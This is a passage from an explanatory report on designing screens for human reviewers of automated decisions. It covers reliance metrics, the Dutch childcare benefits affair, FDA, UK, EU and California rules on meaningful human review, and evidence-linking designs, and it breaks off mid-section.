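# Presenting evidence alongside predictions in human review of automated decisions

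## What a reviewer has to do, and how to tell whether they do it well

In human review of automated decisions, a person, the reviewer, checks what a computer model proposes or decides about a case and can change it. Benefit offices do this with claims, banks with loan applications, and hospitals with scans. The model's output for a case is its prediction, which may be a label, a score or a recommended decision. The reviewer may also have the source material, which consists of the documents, records or images about the case and the rules that apply to it. Usually only part of that material is relevant to the decision. That part is the evidence, whichever decision it supports.

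Organisations add a reviewer because models make mistakes, and sometimes because the law requires one. A reviewer only helps if they can spot the mistakes, and that depends a good deal on what the screen shows. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind in which people relied too much on the model when they saw its labels, explanation and confidence, but not when they saw only search results and evidence. Comparing screens first requires knowing what the reviewer is supposed to do and how to score it.

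### Checking a prediction and deciding a case

A reviewer can ask "Is the model right?" or "What should happen in this case?" These questions sound similar, and people confuse them. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) distinguish them with the example of a forensic analyst, who has to judge both whether the files point to a particular suspect and whether to trust the software that proposes a match. A reviewer who checks a prediction starts from the model's answer and looks for reasons to doubt it, while a reviewer who decides a case starts from the source material and the rule and reaches an answer that may differ from the model's.

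Checking a model's prediction usually takes less time than deciding the case from scratch, which is much of the reason for using a model. A reviewer who sees a reason and the document behind it can check whether the document supports the reason. But if they see only a score, such as 0.91, they can't compare it with anything in the file, so they must either accept it or ignore it and decide the case themselves.

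### A score without grounds: the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch officials worked in that position for years. From 2013 the benefits arm of the Dutch tax administration used a "risk classification model" to pick out childcare benefit applications that were likely to be incorrect. The country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2020), described the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (on the processing of applicants' nationality). The model was trained on past examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with them on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the nursery, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Officials manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. (The benefits office also gave a slightly different account, in which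 officials in principle checked everything above 0.8 and then the next-highest scores.) The official looked at the data the parent had entered, or contacted the parent, and judged whether the parent was entitled to the money.

The official could not see which indicators had produced the score. The tax administration admitted in writing that the employee handling a case did not know why the system had selected it. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) gives the same account and adds that this official had the power to label the application fraudulent. Amnesty drew on the data protection authority's report here, so the two accounts are not independent, but the tax administration's own admission establishes that the official lacked this information.

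One of the hidden indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Surviving records show it in use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax administration said it had been used since 2013. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged its use discriminatory. An official who had seen "not a Dutch citizen" among the grounds for a high score could have objected, or at least discounted the score, but officials saw only the number.

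The tax authorities suspended parents' payments and demanded proof, and often did not answer when parents asked what was wrong with their application. They could reclaim everything they had paid a family, easily tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature on a childcare contract. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The number of people harmed is still disputed. Amnesty International wrote of tens of thousands of parents falsely accused, while the news site NL Times (2026), in *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, relayed a report by the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims.

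Amnesty International also lists causes that a better display would not have changed: harsh rules, rigid readings of the law, and pressure on the tax authorities to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection. Officials could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. Still, the office did require a person to examine the high-scoring applications, and that person had no way to check the score. They could decide the case afresh, but without knowing why the computer had flagged it as suspicious.

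### An invented disability claim

In an invented case, someone claims a disability benefit because they have great difficulty walking, and a model proposes refusing the claim with 78% confidence. The file contains two medical documents. In a March 2025 letter, the claimant's GP writes that the claimant can walk 200 metres. In a September 2026 report, a specialist puts the distance at 40 metres. Under version 7 of the rule, in force since 1 July 2026, people who cannot walk more than 50 metres get the benefit. Under version 6, the limit was 20 metres. The reviewer has to catch that the model relied on the GP's letter and that the office configured the model under version 6.

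Version 7 governs this invented claim, and the specialist's report is eighteen months more recent than the GP's letter. On those facts the office should grant the benefit. What makes the case awkward is how the two mistakes combine:

| Walking distance used | Version 6 (limit 20 m) | Version 7 (limit 50 m) |
|---|---|---|
| GP letter: 200 m | Refuse | Refuse |
| Specialist report: 40 m | Refuse | Grant |

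A reviewer who finds the newer report but applies the old limit will confirm the refusal, because 40 is more than 20. A reviewer who knows the new limit but reads only the GP's letter will also confirm it. Both will make the same decision as a reviewer who checked nothing, while feeling that they have been diligent.

The invented case also shows how much checking can differ from deciding. A reviewer who checks whether the refusal follows from the model's inputs will find that it does, because 200 metres is well over 20. But the inputs are wrong, and the reviewer has to go to the source material to find that out.

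The 78% isn't much use either. At best, it means that among many predictions with the same confidence, about 78 in 100 are right. It doesn't show which letter the model used or which limit it applied. If the office established the figure by comparing predictions with decisions made under version 6, nobody has any particular reason to believe it after 1 July 2026.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and neglect information that contradicts it. They distinguish errors of commission, where a person follows the suggestion despite contrary information, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. In the invented case, a reviewer who reads "40 metres" and knows the limit is 50 but still confirms the refusal makes an error of commission. A reviewer who doesn't consider whether the rule has changed,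 because no warning appeared, makes an error of omission.

But a single decision does not reveal the bias. The reviewer who confirmed the refusal may have deferred to the model, or may have read every page carefully and misremembered the limit. We can learn how people review only by counting outcomes over many cases.

### Four outcomes, and what accuracy leaves out

When the decision is yes or no, there are four possible outcomes:

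| | Reviewer accepts the prediction | Reviewer rejects the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| Model wrong | Overreliance | Correct decision |

Overreliance is accepting the model's prediction when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Confirming the refusal in the invented case would be overreliance, whatever went on in the reviewer's head. (With more than two possible answers there is a further way to fail: the reviewer can reject a wrong prediction and replace it with another wrong answer.)

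Filling in this table requires knowing the right answer to each case. Experimenters know it because they choose the cases. A benefit office typically learns it from an appeal or a second careful look, and for many cases never learns it.

The most obvious and most popular summary is overall accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people working with AI advice and found that 16 of them used it. But accuracy can hide most of what matters about a review, as an invented example shows. Suppose two groups of reviewers each handle 200 cases, and the model is right in 160 of them. One group uses screen A and the other uses screen B.

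| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions where the model is right (160 cases) | 152 | 140 |
| Correct decisions where the model is wrong (40 cases) | 10 | 22 |
| Overall accuracy | 81% | 81% |
| Overreliance, as a share of wrong predictions | 75% | 45% |
| Under-reliance, as a share of right predictions | 5% | 12.5% |

Each group makes 38 wrong decisions. With screen A, 30 of them are the model's own errors passing through and 8 are errors the reviewers introduced. With screen B the figures are 18 and 20. If the reviewers are there to catch the model's errors, screen B more than doubles the catch, and the accuracy figure gives no hint of it. (A reviewer who clicked "accept" 200 times without reading a word would score 80%.)

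Whether screen B is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and accuracy counts wrongful refusals and wrongful grants equally. Screen B's reviewers overturned 20 correct predictions. If most of those became wrongful refusals, a benefit office might reasonably prefer screen A.

Judging reviewers by accuracy also rewards deference more as the model improves. If the reviewers kept the same habits as in the table but the model were right in 190 of the 200 cases, screen A's accuracy would rise to about 92% and screen B's only to about 86%. Anyone choosing by accuracy would now pick screen A, although its reviewers would still let three out of four model errors through.

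The same thing happened in an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Adding written explanations to a model's advice raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The explanations didn't measurably improve how well participants caught errors, though the overall figure alone would have suggested that they helped.

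### The reliance ratios

Splitting the cases by whether the model was right is a big improvement, but it doesn't show how the advice affected the reviewer's judgement. A reviewer who accepts a correct prediction may have recognised that it was correct, or may already have thought the same thing. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have the reviewer answer twice, once alone and again after seeing the advice.

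The initial answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the initial answer and the advice agree, because there nobody can tell whom the reviewer relied on. From the rest they build two ratios:

**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = initially wrong answers that the reviewer corrected after right advice ÷ all initially wrong answers that met right advice

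**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = initially right answers that the reviewer kept against wrong advice ÷ all initially right answers that met wrong advice

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1. A reviewer who always follows the model's advice scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, while one who always keeps their own answer scores 0 on RAIR and 1 on RSR. Scoring high on both requires some ability to tell good advice from bad.

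The invented screens can show what the ratios add if we assume that both groups answered alone first, with identical results. Each group was right in 110 of the 160 cases where the model was right, and in 30 of the 40 where it was wrong. We also assume that nobody changed an answer the model agreed with. With screen A, reviewers then corrected 42 of their 50 initial errors after right advice (RAIR 84%) but kept only 10 of 30 right answers against wrong advice (RSR 33%). With screen B, they corrected 30 of 50 (RAIR 60%) and kept 22 of 30 (RSR 73%). Reviewers using screen A therefore gave up 20 correct answers. This is more worrying than "75% overreliance" because they would have handled those 20 cases properly without the model.

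Schemmer and colleagues use "over-reliance" only for those 20 cases, where a reviewer abandons a right answer. The broader definition above covers all 30 wrong predictions that screen A's reviewers accepted, including the 10 they would have got wrong anyway. Raees and Papangelis found the literature evenly split between the two definitions, with ten studies using each, so figures for "overreliance" from different papers may not measure the same thing.

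Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the model's advice was wrong on half of them. With plain advice, participants corrected 29.59% of their initial errors when the advice was right (RAIR) and kept 71.87% of their right answers when it was wrong (RSR). Their main failing was ignoring good advice, which can't be inferred from their final accuracy of 53.94%. For a second group, the researchers highlighted the words that had influenced the prediction. RAIR rose to 38.87%, at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and RSR stayed about the same at 69.45%. These percentages should not be generalized far, because the participants were close to guessing on their own and few offices would keep a model that was wrong half the time.

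The ratios have drawbacks. Answering twice takes time, and committing to an answer first may change how a person treats the advice, which would distort the measurement. More seriously, the ratios leave out some very good reviewing, in which a reviewer first agrees with a wrong prediction and then corrects it. Suppose the reviewer of the invented claim opens the GP's letter first and provisionally answers "refuse". The model's prediction is also "refuse". The reviewer then finds the specialist's report, looks up version 7 and grants the benefit. An office wants reviewers to do this, but neither ratio counts it, because the initial answer and the advice agreed. Schemmer and colleagues class such cases as collaboration and put them outside their scope. An office using the ratios should therefore also count the wrong predictions that reviewers overturned.

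### Discrimination and threshold

Reviewers can also differ in how readily they say yes. A lenient reviewer and a strict one may be equally good at telling cases apart and still make very different mistakes. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, measures leniency separately from this ability.

Take the question "Should the office refuse this claim?" The hit rate, H, is the share of claims deserving refusal that the reviewer does refuse. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of claims deserving the benefit that the reviewer refuses all the same. Benk and Miller use the usual formulas:

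d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z(p) is the point that has a share p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. The curve has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so Z(0.50) = 0. Z(0.80) is 0.84 and Z(0.20) is −0.84.

The formulas assume that every claim gives the reviewer an impression of how strong the grounds for refusal are. These impressions form two bell curves, one for claims that deserve the benefit and another, somewhat to the right, for claims that deserve refusal. The discrimination ability d' is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. When d' is zero, the curves coincide and the reviewer is guessing. The reviewer judges that a claim deserves refusal when the impression is beyond some cut-off, and the decision threshold c is the position of that cut-off relative to the midpoint between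 the peaks. A negative c means that the reviewer readily judges claims to deserve refusal.

Now compare two invented reviewers. One has H = 0.80 and F = 0.20:

d' = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68, and c = −0.5 × (0.84 − 0.84) = 0

The other has H = 0.90 and F = 0.34. Since Z(0.90) = 1.28 and Z(0.34) = −0.41:

d' = 1.28 − (−0.41) = 1.69, and c = −0.5 × (1.28 − 0.41) = −0.43

The two reviewers are equally good at telling deserving claims from undeserving ones. But the reviewer with the lower threshold for refusing a claim refuses 34 of every 100 people who qualify for the benefit, while the other refuses 20. If half the claims are deserving, their accuracy is 78% and 80% respectively, a difference most evaluators would dismiss.

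A screen can produce a shift of this kind. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in word puzzles, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the designs they compared. But participants who saw the model's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than participants working without AI. These were lay people solving puzzles, so it is an open question how far a trained benefits official's threshold would move.

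The formulas work just as well for "Is the model wrong?", with H as the share of wrong predictions the reviewer rejects and F as the share of right ones. For the invented screen A, H is 10/40 = 0.25 and F is 8/160 = 0.05, which gives a d' of 0.97 and a c of 1.16. For screen B, H is 0.55 and F is 0.125, giving 1.28 and 0.51. Screen B's reviewers object to the model much more readily, and they may also be better at recognising its errors. With only 40 wrong predictions to go on, that difference in d' could easily be chance, whereas 22 catches against 10 is harder to put down to luck. (With very few cases a rate can also come out at exactly 0 or 1, where Z is infinite. A common repair is to add half a case to each of the four counts.)

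Anyone reporting a reviewer's threshold for saying "yes" has to state which question the reviewer is answering. If the threshold for "refuse this claim" is low, deserving claimants lose their benefit. But a low threshold for "the model is wrong" lets the invented claimant, who has a specialist's report of 40 metres when the limit is 50, receive the benefit.

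## What the law says a reviewer must be able to see

In the invented example, the reviewer can correct the refusal of the claim only if the specialist's report and the current limit are somewhere they will look. The law mostly doesn't require organisations to put them there. Several legal texts exempt an organisation from some other set of rules if a person really can check the model's output. The EU's AI Act does impose a direct duty, but legislators have postponed it to December 2027 at the earliest.

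### The FDA's guidance on clinical software

The most specific text is about medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted programs that advise health professionals if they meet four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document dated 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets them. Under the first three, an exempt program does not analyse medical images or signals, works from ordinary medical information such as lab results and practice guidelines, and makes recommendations without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.

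Criterion 4 is the one that concerns the screen. The developer must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it. The FDA recommends providing:

- **Intended use:** what the program is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients.
- **Required inputs:** what medical information the program needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be, in plain language.
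- **The algorithm and its validation:** a plain account of the general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that the professional can judge whether it suits their own patients.
- **The individual patient:** the relevant facts about this patient and what remains unknown, including input values that are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

Only the last of these has to be in the program's output. The developer may put the other three in the labelling, the written material that comes with the product. So a developer could follow the advice by showing a good summary of the patient and putting the rest in a manual, even if no reviewer reads it.

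The FDA also wants the user to be able to identify and access the sources behind a recommendation, such as a practice guideline "with the date or version". It warns against information overload and advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available as appropriate, but it leaves them to work out which information is most relevant.

One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatment options for a patient with end-stage kidney disease. The program takes the diagnosis, lab results and demographics from the patient's record and applies practice guidelines to them. To meet Criterion 4, the developer names the guidelines, and the output describes how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria for each treatment. The output also indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. The decision must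 not be urgent, and the doctor must have the time and training to understand the guidelines.

A benefit office is outside the FDA's remit, but it could copy the pattern. For the invented claim, the screen might read "Walking distance: 200 m (GP letter, March 2025). Limit: 20 m (rule version 6)." A reviewer who knows that version 7 has been in force since July would see at once that the program used the wrong version. The other mistake, missing the specialist's report, would be harder to spot. The program had a walking distance from the GP letter, so no missing-data warning would appear, and nothing would lead the reviewer to the report. The FDA says that the inputs should not omit material information, but the program can't display a warning about a document it missed.

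The FDA also describes programs that fail Criterion 4. One suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the labelling covers its purpose, users, patients and outputs. It fails because the doctor can't tell which information it took from the record or the radiologist's report, whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Another program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. Its inputs are clear, but the doctor can't read the full studies or see which of them best match the patient. Both developers have disclosed a fair amount about their programs in general, but the doctor can't check a particular recommendation for a particular patient.

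Software that supports an urgent decision cannot satisfy Criterion 4, whatever it displays. The FDA reasons that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias increases when someone has to act fast. It cites only a 2004 conference paper for the second point. An alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore remains a device, however much explanation comes with it. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits reviewer who has a few minutes for each file, although that decision would not usually be called time-critical.

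The statute is binding, but it only determines whether software is exempt from regulation as a device. The guidance is advice, and developers may meet Criterion 4 in some other way. Neither creates a general duty to show doctors anything. A program that fails Criterion 4 can still go on the market as a device, subject to the FDA's requirements for devices. A program that analyses X-rays fails Criterion 1, so even a perfect explanation would not exempt it.

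The US rule HTI-1, which the federal health IT office finalised in December 2023, came closer to a direct duty. It required developers of certified health record software to give users access to "source attributes" of the predictive tools they supplied, including each tool's intended use, training data and validation performance. In December 2025 the same office proposed removing the requirement, so a hospital should check the current certification criteria before relying on it.

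### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

UK law has a similar threshold, but it applies to decisions about people in general. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added Articles 22A to 22D to the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, and they have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The law permits many such decisions, but if one has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must give them information about it and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

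The law is stricter for the hypothetical disability claim because the file contains medical evidence. Article 22B prohibits significant, solely automated decisions based on health data unless one of two conditions is met. The first is that the person has given explicit consent. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law, and there are also reasons of substantial public interest. If the reviewer's check is not meaningful and the office can't meet either condition, the refusal is unlawful even if it is correct.

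Parliament did not define "meaningful". Whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the organisation reached the decision by profiling, and ministers can settle particular kinds of case by regulation. The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are not "entirely automated" as long as the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An "accept" button would satisfy that test, but Parliament chose different wording for everyone else.

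The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has proposed more detailed criteria. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), the reviewer should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
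- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- weigh the relevant data and other factors that the decision rested on.

The ICO expects human involvement in every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review has to happen before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved.

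The last criterion has the clearest consequences for what the screen shows, but it covers only the data and factors "on which the decision was based". In the invented case, these are the GP's letter and the 20-metre limit. A reviewer could consider both conscientiously and still confirm the refusal. To catch the error, an office has to read the criterion more broadly and also show the reviewer relevant documents that the model did not use.

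The guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still refers to the regulator's "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products". The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, under regulations that the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected to come into force on 12 May.

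### When recruiters thought they were deciding

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO also engaged with more than 30 employers, who took part voluntarily, about their use of automated recruitment tools. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager reviewed the scores and selected the candidates. According to *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report on these tools, the evidence indicated that these employers were making solely automated decisions in practice.

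In one case study, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green, and a manager can also open each candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject them. The green candidates may well get a meaningful review in the same process and on the same screen.

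This case suggests that making information available may not be enough to comply. The manager could easily open the red candidates' answers and had the authority to change the outcome, but used the colours to decide which answers were worth reading. If the tool wrongly rated a good candidate red, the manager was least likely to read the answers that could have revealed the mistake. The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, with CVs and other material available, before deciding.

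The findings show that employers can sincerely misjudge their own reviewing, but not how often they do, because the roughly 30 volunteers are not a representative sample and the ICO doesn't say how many made up "most". The findings are still a reason to distrust surveys in which organisations describe their own checks, since many of the recruiters would presumably have reported checking too. For example, the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking.

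Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a stricter standard. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee argues that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

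This kind of independence would be harder to achieve than anything on the ICO's list. In Benk and Miller's puzzle experiment, just seeing a recommendation lowered the amount of evidence people needed before saying yes. Under a strict reading of the committee's standard, an office might have to ask for the reviewer's own view before showing the model's recommendation. But the report only makes recommendations to the government, which had two months to reply. The deadline passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

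### The EU's two sets of rules

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's older rule on automated decisions, still restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. European data protection authorities have long held that a token human review does not take a decision outside the article. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, describes a 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. So an organisation can't assume it falls outside Article 22 merely because someone later makes the final decision.

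In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. *Automated decisions*, published by the CNIL, the French authority that cooperated in the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes this. It told reporters that its policies include human review and that it would appeal, according to a news report on Euronext. Since the dispute is about whether anyone reviewed the deactivations, it offers little guidance on what a reviewer needs to see.

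The AI Act is more specific. It imposes duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems and on the organisations that deploy them. Systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits are on the high-risk list, so the invented claim would fall under these articles if the office were in the EU:

- **Article 12** requires the system to be capable of logging events automatically.
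- **Article 13** requires instructions that enable deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and the measures for human oversight.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it.
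- **Article 26** requires deployers to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

These logs are mainly for tracing risks and monitoring how the system operates. For most systems, Article 12 does not specifically require a record of what the reviewer saw on the screen. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, where the logs must identify the people who verified the result. The later section on versions covers what a useful record of a decision contains.

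None of these four articles applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending regulation whose EUR-Lex entry is dated 24 July, deferred them just before they were due to take effect. The law firm Garrigues gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products.

Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Eduverse's copy of the amended text, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether anybody can use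 the right before then.

Article 86 protects the claimant, but it also matters to the reviewer. The Dutch officials in the childcare benefits affair did not know why the computer had selected a parent's application, so they could not have told the parent. The ICO's draft guidance sets a similar expectation for solely automated decisions. As the law firm Slaughter and May points out, the person should learn which specific aspects of their case influenced the outcome, and a general privacy notice is not enough.

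### California's definition

California's privacy regulator has written the most usable definition of human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To fall outside them, a business must involve a person who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to change the decision. According to Rijo, the state approved the rules on 23 September 2025, and the duties for automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027.

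The phrase about other relevant information covers what the ICO's wording leaves out. In the invented case, it would include the specialist's report, whether or not the model had used it. The rules apply only to businesses, so a public benefit office would not have to follow them, even in California.

### What the screen would have to contain

Put together, the texts give a fairly complete specification for the invented claim:

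| What the reviewer can see or do | In the invented claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The data the model used | GP's letter, March 2025: 200 metres | FDA (advice); ICO (draft) |
| Missing or corrupted data | For example, a page that did not scan | FDA (advice) |
| Other relevant information | Specialist's report, September 2026: 40 metres | California (binding on businesses from January 2027) |
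| The rule, with its date or version | Version 6: limit of 20 metres | FDA (advice) |
| How the facts match the rule | 200 is more than 20, so refuse | FDA (advice) |
| The model's purpose, workings and limits | Configured and tested under version 6 | FDA (advice); ICO (draft); AI Act (binding from December 2027) |
| A way to change the outcome | Grant the benefit | ICO (draft); California (from January 2027); AI Act (from December 2027) |

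No law now in force would require a UK benefit office to provide everything on this list. Article 22A applies to the office, but its only wording on the subject is "meaningful human involvement".

The table also doesn't cover layout. The specialist's report could appear beside the GP's letter or three clicks away, and the refusal could appear before or after the evidence. In its draft impact assessment, the ICO considered going further, with detailed guidance on degrees of human involvement, clear direction on which count as meaningful, and a review of technical measures. It rejected this option as too demanding to deliver, for itself and for smaller organisations in particular.

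Rules that require proof that the screen works are rarer still. The FDA comes closest, saying that developers may need to do usability testing "in some cases". A usability test might show that doctors can find and understand the basis of a recommendation, but that wouldn't show that they reject the wrong ones. Crick cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green argued that such policies often assign people a task that, on the evidence, they can't perform reliably, and that they may give false reassurance about a flawed system.

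The design of a screen can undo the benefit of the information on it, as in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues. An office could build a screen that encourages overreliance and still satisfy every row of the table. The office would have to run a trial to find out whether its screen helps reviewers catch errors, and none of these texts clearly requires one.

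## Putting the source material where the reviewer will read it

The legal texts contain little about where on the screen the source material should go. A screen usually shows facts about a case, such as a walking distance, an income or a date of diagnosis, and a reviewer can check a fact only by finding the passage it came from. A reviewer with a 60-page file and a few minutes may not look for the passage. The software can do most of the searching if it records where it found each fact and opens the file at that passage.

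### From a value back to the page

The most detailed specification comes from finance. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes that each value a program reads from an invoice or bank statement should reach the reviewer in an "evidence packet". The proposal is theoretical, and Lonkar didn't try it on reviewers, but it is specific enough to build from. The program would work roughly like this:

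1. It extracts the value, along with its unit, the period it covers and the person or company it concerns.
2. It keeps the passage verbatim, as a separate entry, so that later processing can't overwrite what the document says.
3. It stores the place: the document, the page and the coordinates of the region on the page.
4. When the reviewer selects the value, it opens the original page with that region marked.
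5. If it looked for something and didn't find it, it records that too.

The packet also contains the table row and column, any rule the program used to convert the text into a standard value, the program's confidence in that value, and the result of any consistency check.

Lonkar gives the example of a payroll payment printed on a bank statement as "(480,000.00)", where the brackets mean that money went out. If the program records it as money coming in, the running balance no longer adds up, so a check fails and the payment goes to a reviewer. The packet shows the printed figure, the converted figure and the column, so the reviewer can tell whether the program misread the characters, lost the minus sign in conversion or assigned the number to the wrong column. Lonkar also warns that a failed check proves only that the figures disagree, since the mistake may be in the bank's own document.

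Keeping the exact words makes another check possible when a language model does the extracting. Software can search the document for the quoted words, and if they aren't there, the model has misquoted or made them up. (With scanned pages the search has to tolerate a few misread characters.)

For the GP's letter in the invented disability claim, the packet might look like this:

| Part of the packet | Invented claim |
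|---|---|
| Value | Walking distance: 200 m |
| Words in the letter | "can walk 200 metres" |
| Place | GP letter, page 1, second paragraph |
| Person and date | The claimant, March 2025 |
| Conversion | None |
| Confidence in this reading | 99% |
| Check against the rest of the file | Conflict: specialist's report, September 2026, 40 m |

The 99% refers only to whether the program read the letter correctly, while the invented model's 78% refers to the refusal. If the screen shows one percentage without a label, the reviewer could easily mistake it for the other.

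Lonkar wants the program to store the printed words, the standard value and the interpretation separately, so that a reviewer can see which one is wrong. In this invented packet, all three would be right, since 200 metres is over the limit in either version, and a reviewer could check everything in it about the GP's letter and find no mistake. Only the last row leads to the specialist's report, and the program can fill in that row only if it searched the whole file instead of stopping at the first distance it found.

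### Saying what the program did not find

An empty box on a screen is ambiguous. Lonkar insists on separate labels for information that is missing, illegible, not applicable or not present. In the invented claim, an office could use "missing" for a hospital letter that the claimant mentioned but nobody sent, and "illegible" for a page that scanned badly. "Not applicable" would suit a question about children when the claimant has none. "Not present" would mean that the program read the GP's letter and found nothing about walking aids. The reviewer should use the label to decide whether to request the letter, rescan the page or move on.

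"Not present" is also only as reliable as the search behind it. For *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses a language model to extract individual claims from scientific papers. When they tested this step against two existing lists of claims, it recovered 88% of one and 62% of the other. They attribute the lower figure partly to errors in that list, which another model had generated. So a note saying "no other walking distance found" should name the documents the program searched. If the specialist's report in the invented case isn't among them, the reviewer will know to check it.

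### Links

Once the program has stored the passage and its place, the designer can present them in several ways. For the invented GP letter, the options are:

| Display | What the reviewer sees | What checking takes |
|---|---|---|
| Link | "Source: GP letter" | Opening the letter and finding the sentence |
| Passage in the window | The sentence, quoted in a panel | Reading the sentence, without its surroundings |
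| Document alongside | The letter, open at the sentence | Reading as much of the letter as seems necessary |
| Claim-by-claim matching | Each statement paired with a passage, with gaps flagged | Judging each pair |

Links to sources are the easiest option to build, but people usually don't open them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI system answered each question and was wrong half the time. Half of its answers came with three links to real, relevant and mostly accurate web pages. When an answer had links, participants opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time.

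The links changed what people accepted all the same. The table gives the share of participants who agreed with Theta:

| Theta's answer | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Right, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |

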